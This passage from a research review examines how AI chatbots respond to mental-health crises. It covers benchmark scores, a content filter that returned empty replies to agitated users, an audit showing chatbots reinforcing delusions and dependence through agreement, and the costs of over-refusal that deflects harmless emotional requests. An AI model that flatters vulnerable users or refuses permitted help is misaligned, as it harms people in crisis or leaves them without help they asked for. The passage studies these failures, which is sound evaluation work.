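| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Practical resources | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| De-escalation | 46.0 | 74.6 |
| Disclaimers | 8.3 | 84.6 |

Most models did well when they only had to avoid something and worse when they had to act. Several met over 85% of the criteria for compassion but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. The low score for disclaimers may matter less than it seems, because the software that drafted the lists was instructed to cover disclaimers every time, and the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply contained an adequate one.

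The models did not become markedly more guarded as the danger grew. They scored 0.716 when a user's intention to do harm was unclear and 0.707 when it was explicit. This is evidence against blanket refusal, but the models also did no better when the need was most urgent.

Rein and colleagues emphasise a gap between recognising a crisis and acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for practical resources. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article that appears to describe the same study, reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources.

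The detailed results are less severe than that summary suggests. The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with this gap and found that 77% named a crisis line or emergency service and 94.5% offered some route to human help. If the sample is typical, only about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis offered no such route (5.5% of 35.3%). The more common failure was incomplete or overly general advice, much like the referrals that users in Tang and colleagues' study disliked.

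Longer replies also tended to score higher, perhaps because they have room to satisfy more criteria. The leading model's typical reply was 747 words, which may be more than someone in crisis wants to read, while the median model's was 320. A simple adjustment for length moved the leading model from first place to seventh.

One result does show a restriction misfiring. A content filter caused a model to return nothing in 7.5% of conversations. The filter blocked replies in 34.2% of conversations with an escalating pattern, leaving agitated users without an answer. It did so in only 0.8% of conversations about planning suicide, which a developer would presumably most want to catch. A filter that reacts to heated language might behave like this, though the researchers could not see how it worked. A benchmark that rewards refusals would have counted every empty reply as a success.

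Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes another test with the same mixed result. The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The six leading models it tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

### Support that makes things worse

A chatbot can also do harm by engaging too willingly. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues looked for conversations in which ordinary support reinforced a user's illness. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as seeking agreement or help with a risky plan. A Claude model played each user in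 three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Other Claude models rated the replies for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

Ratings were highest with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and they generally rose as conversations went on. They were significantly lower when the simulated user was a psychologically healthy adult with the same aims. The harm often came from behaviour that would be kind in another setting. Agreement may comfort someone who doubts herself but strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis, and constant availability may deepen the dependence of someone who fears abandonment.

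The researchers then took the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer version, and let the same chatbot continue. Its next five replies were an estimated 0.41 points less concerning than those in an unchanged copy of the conversation. The effect is small, but it came from improving one reply, not from ending the conversation.

The judging model also rated therapeutic quality, which tended to be higher when concerning behaviour was lower, so the safer replies were not simply colder. But Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that improving one aspect of a reply can worsen another. For example, more empathy might reduce openly harmful replies but make users more dependent.

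The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, cautions that the results do not estimate how often such conversations happen in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. The chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Clinicians' ratings of single replies correlated only moderately with the judging model's (0.49), but slightly less with one another's (0.41).

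A simple rule limiting emotional conversation might prevent some of the failures that Weilnhammer and colleagues found, but it could worsen those in *DistressBench*, where models already did too little. To tell the two situations apart, a model has to understand the person it is talking to, and removing the domain would take away that ability.

### What developers publish

According to Ni and Yang's summary of their published safeguards, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid replies that may encourage self-harm, and use refusals that end the dialogue and direct the user to crisis services. The companies describe how they test these safeguards in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The tests often include outside audits and long conversations. The summary makes at least OpenAI's policies sound blunter than they are. In its own account of its work with mental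 health experts, OpenAI emphasises recognising distress and responding with care.

A company's success rate in dangerous conversations means little without a matching figure for the harmless emotional requests that its model deflects. The arithmetic of rare events explains why. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of the ChatGPT users who express suicidal planning or intent, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. These two rates are invented, but the 0.15% of users in the first group is OpenAI's estimate. The filter would flag

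- correctly: 0.15% × 95% ≈ 0.14% of users
- wrongly: 99.85% × 1% ≈ 1.00% of users

The filter would be wrong about roughly seven in every eight users it flags. With 700 million weekly users, it would wrongly flag about seven million people a week and correctly flag one million. People who write about a death, a divorce or a bad week would probably be wrongly flagged more often than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet.

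What a chatbot does after a false alarm matters as much as the error rate. A false alarm does the user little harm if the chatbot adds a crisis number below the bereavement email, but if it sends the number instead of the email, she doesn't get the help she asked for. Ni and Yang point out that research on refusal mostly measures whether a model refuses and seldom how, so a published over-refusal rate would need to distinguish these two outcomes.

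### Why the causes are hard to separate

When a chatbot deflects an emotional request, an outsider usually cannot tell why. Training may have made the model more inclined to refuse, for instance by strengthening its refusal direction. The company's hidden instructions may forbid the subject. A separate classifier may have intercepted the model's reply before it reached the user. One interviewee thought she could tell when a "safety model" had taken over, but she was guessing from the change in tone.

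The tests don't resolve this because they weren't run on the products the interviewees used. Weilnhammer and colleagues reached the models through programming interfaces, without the consumer apps' instructions, memory and extra safety software. Rein and colleagues also used programming interfaces, with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, but at least one model still came with a filter. They found that the filter materially changed how two versions of the same model compared.

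Rein and colleagues tried to separate ability from willingness. They showed pairs of replies to 22 of the models. In each pair, the model had written one reply, and the other met a criterion that the model's reply had failed. They first asked which was the better message to send, then revealed the criterion and asked which reply satisfied it. Of the weight that models had lost, 85.0% came from criteria where the model did not prefer the better reply at first but applied the criterion correctly once it saw it. Only 4.1% came from criteria that the model could not apply even after seeing them.

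Most of these failures therefore do not look like missing knowledge, although recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. When the researchers gave models their own explanation of what had been missing, the new reply met the criterion only 53.2% of the time. Some of the models' preferences may also have been reasonable, since they sometimes defended leaving something out, and the study did not settle whether they were right.

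Even this probe compares the restricted model only with itself. To measure how much capability a restriction removes, researchers would need the same model without it, which the public doesn't have. A developer could run its chatbot on the same random sample of emotional requests with the classifier and hidden instructions switched on and off, and have people judge the replies without knowing which setting produced them. That would isolate the effect of those two layers. The effect of training would remain unknown unless the developer had also kept a version of the model from before it was trained to hold back.
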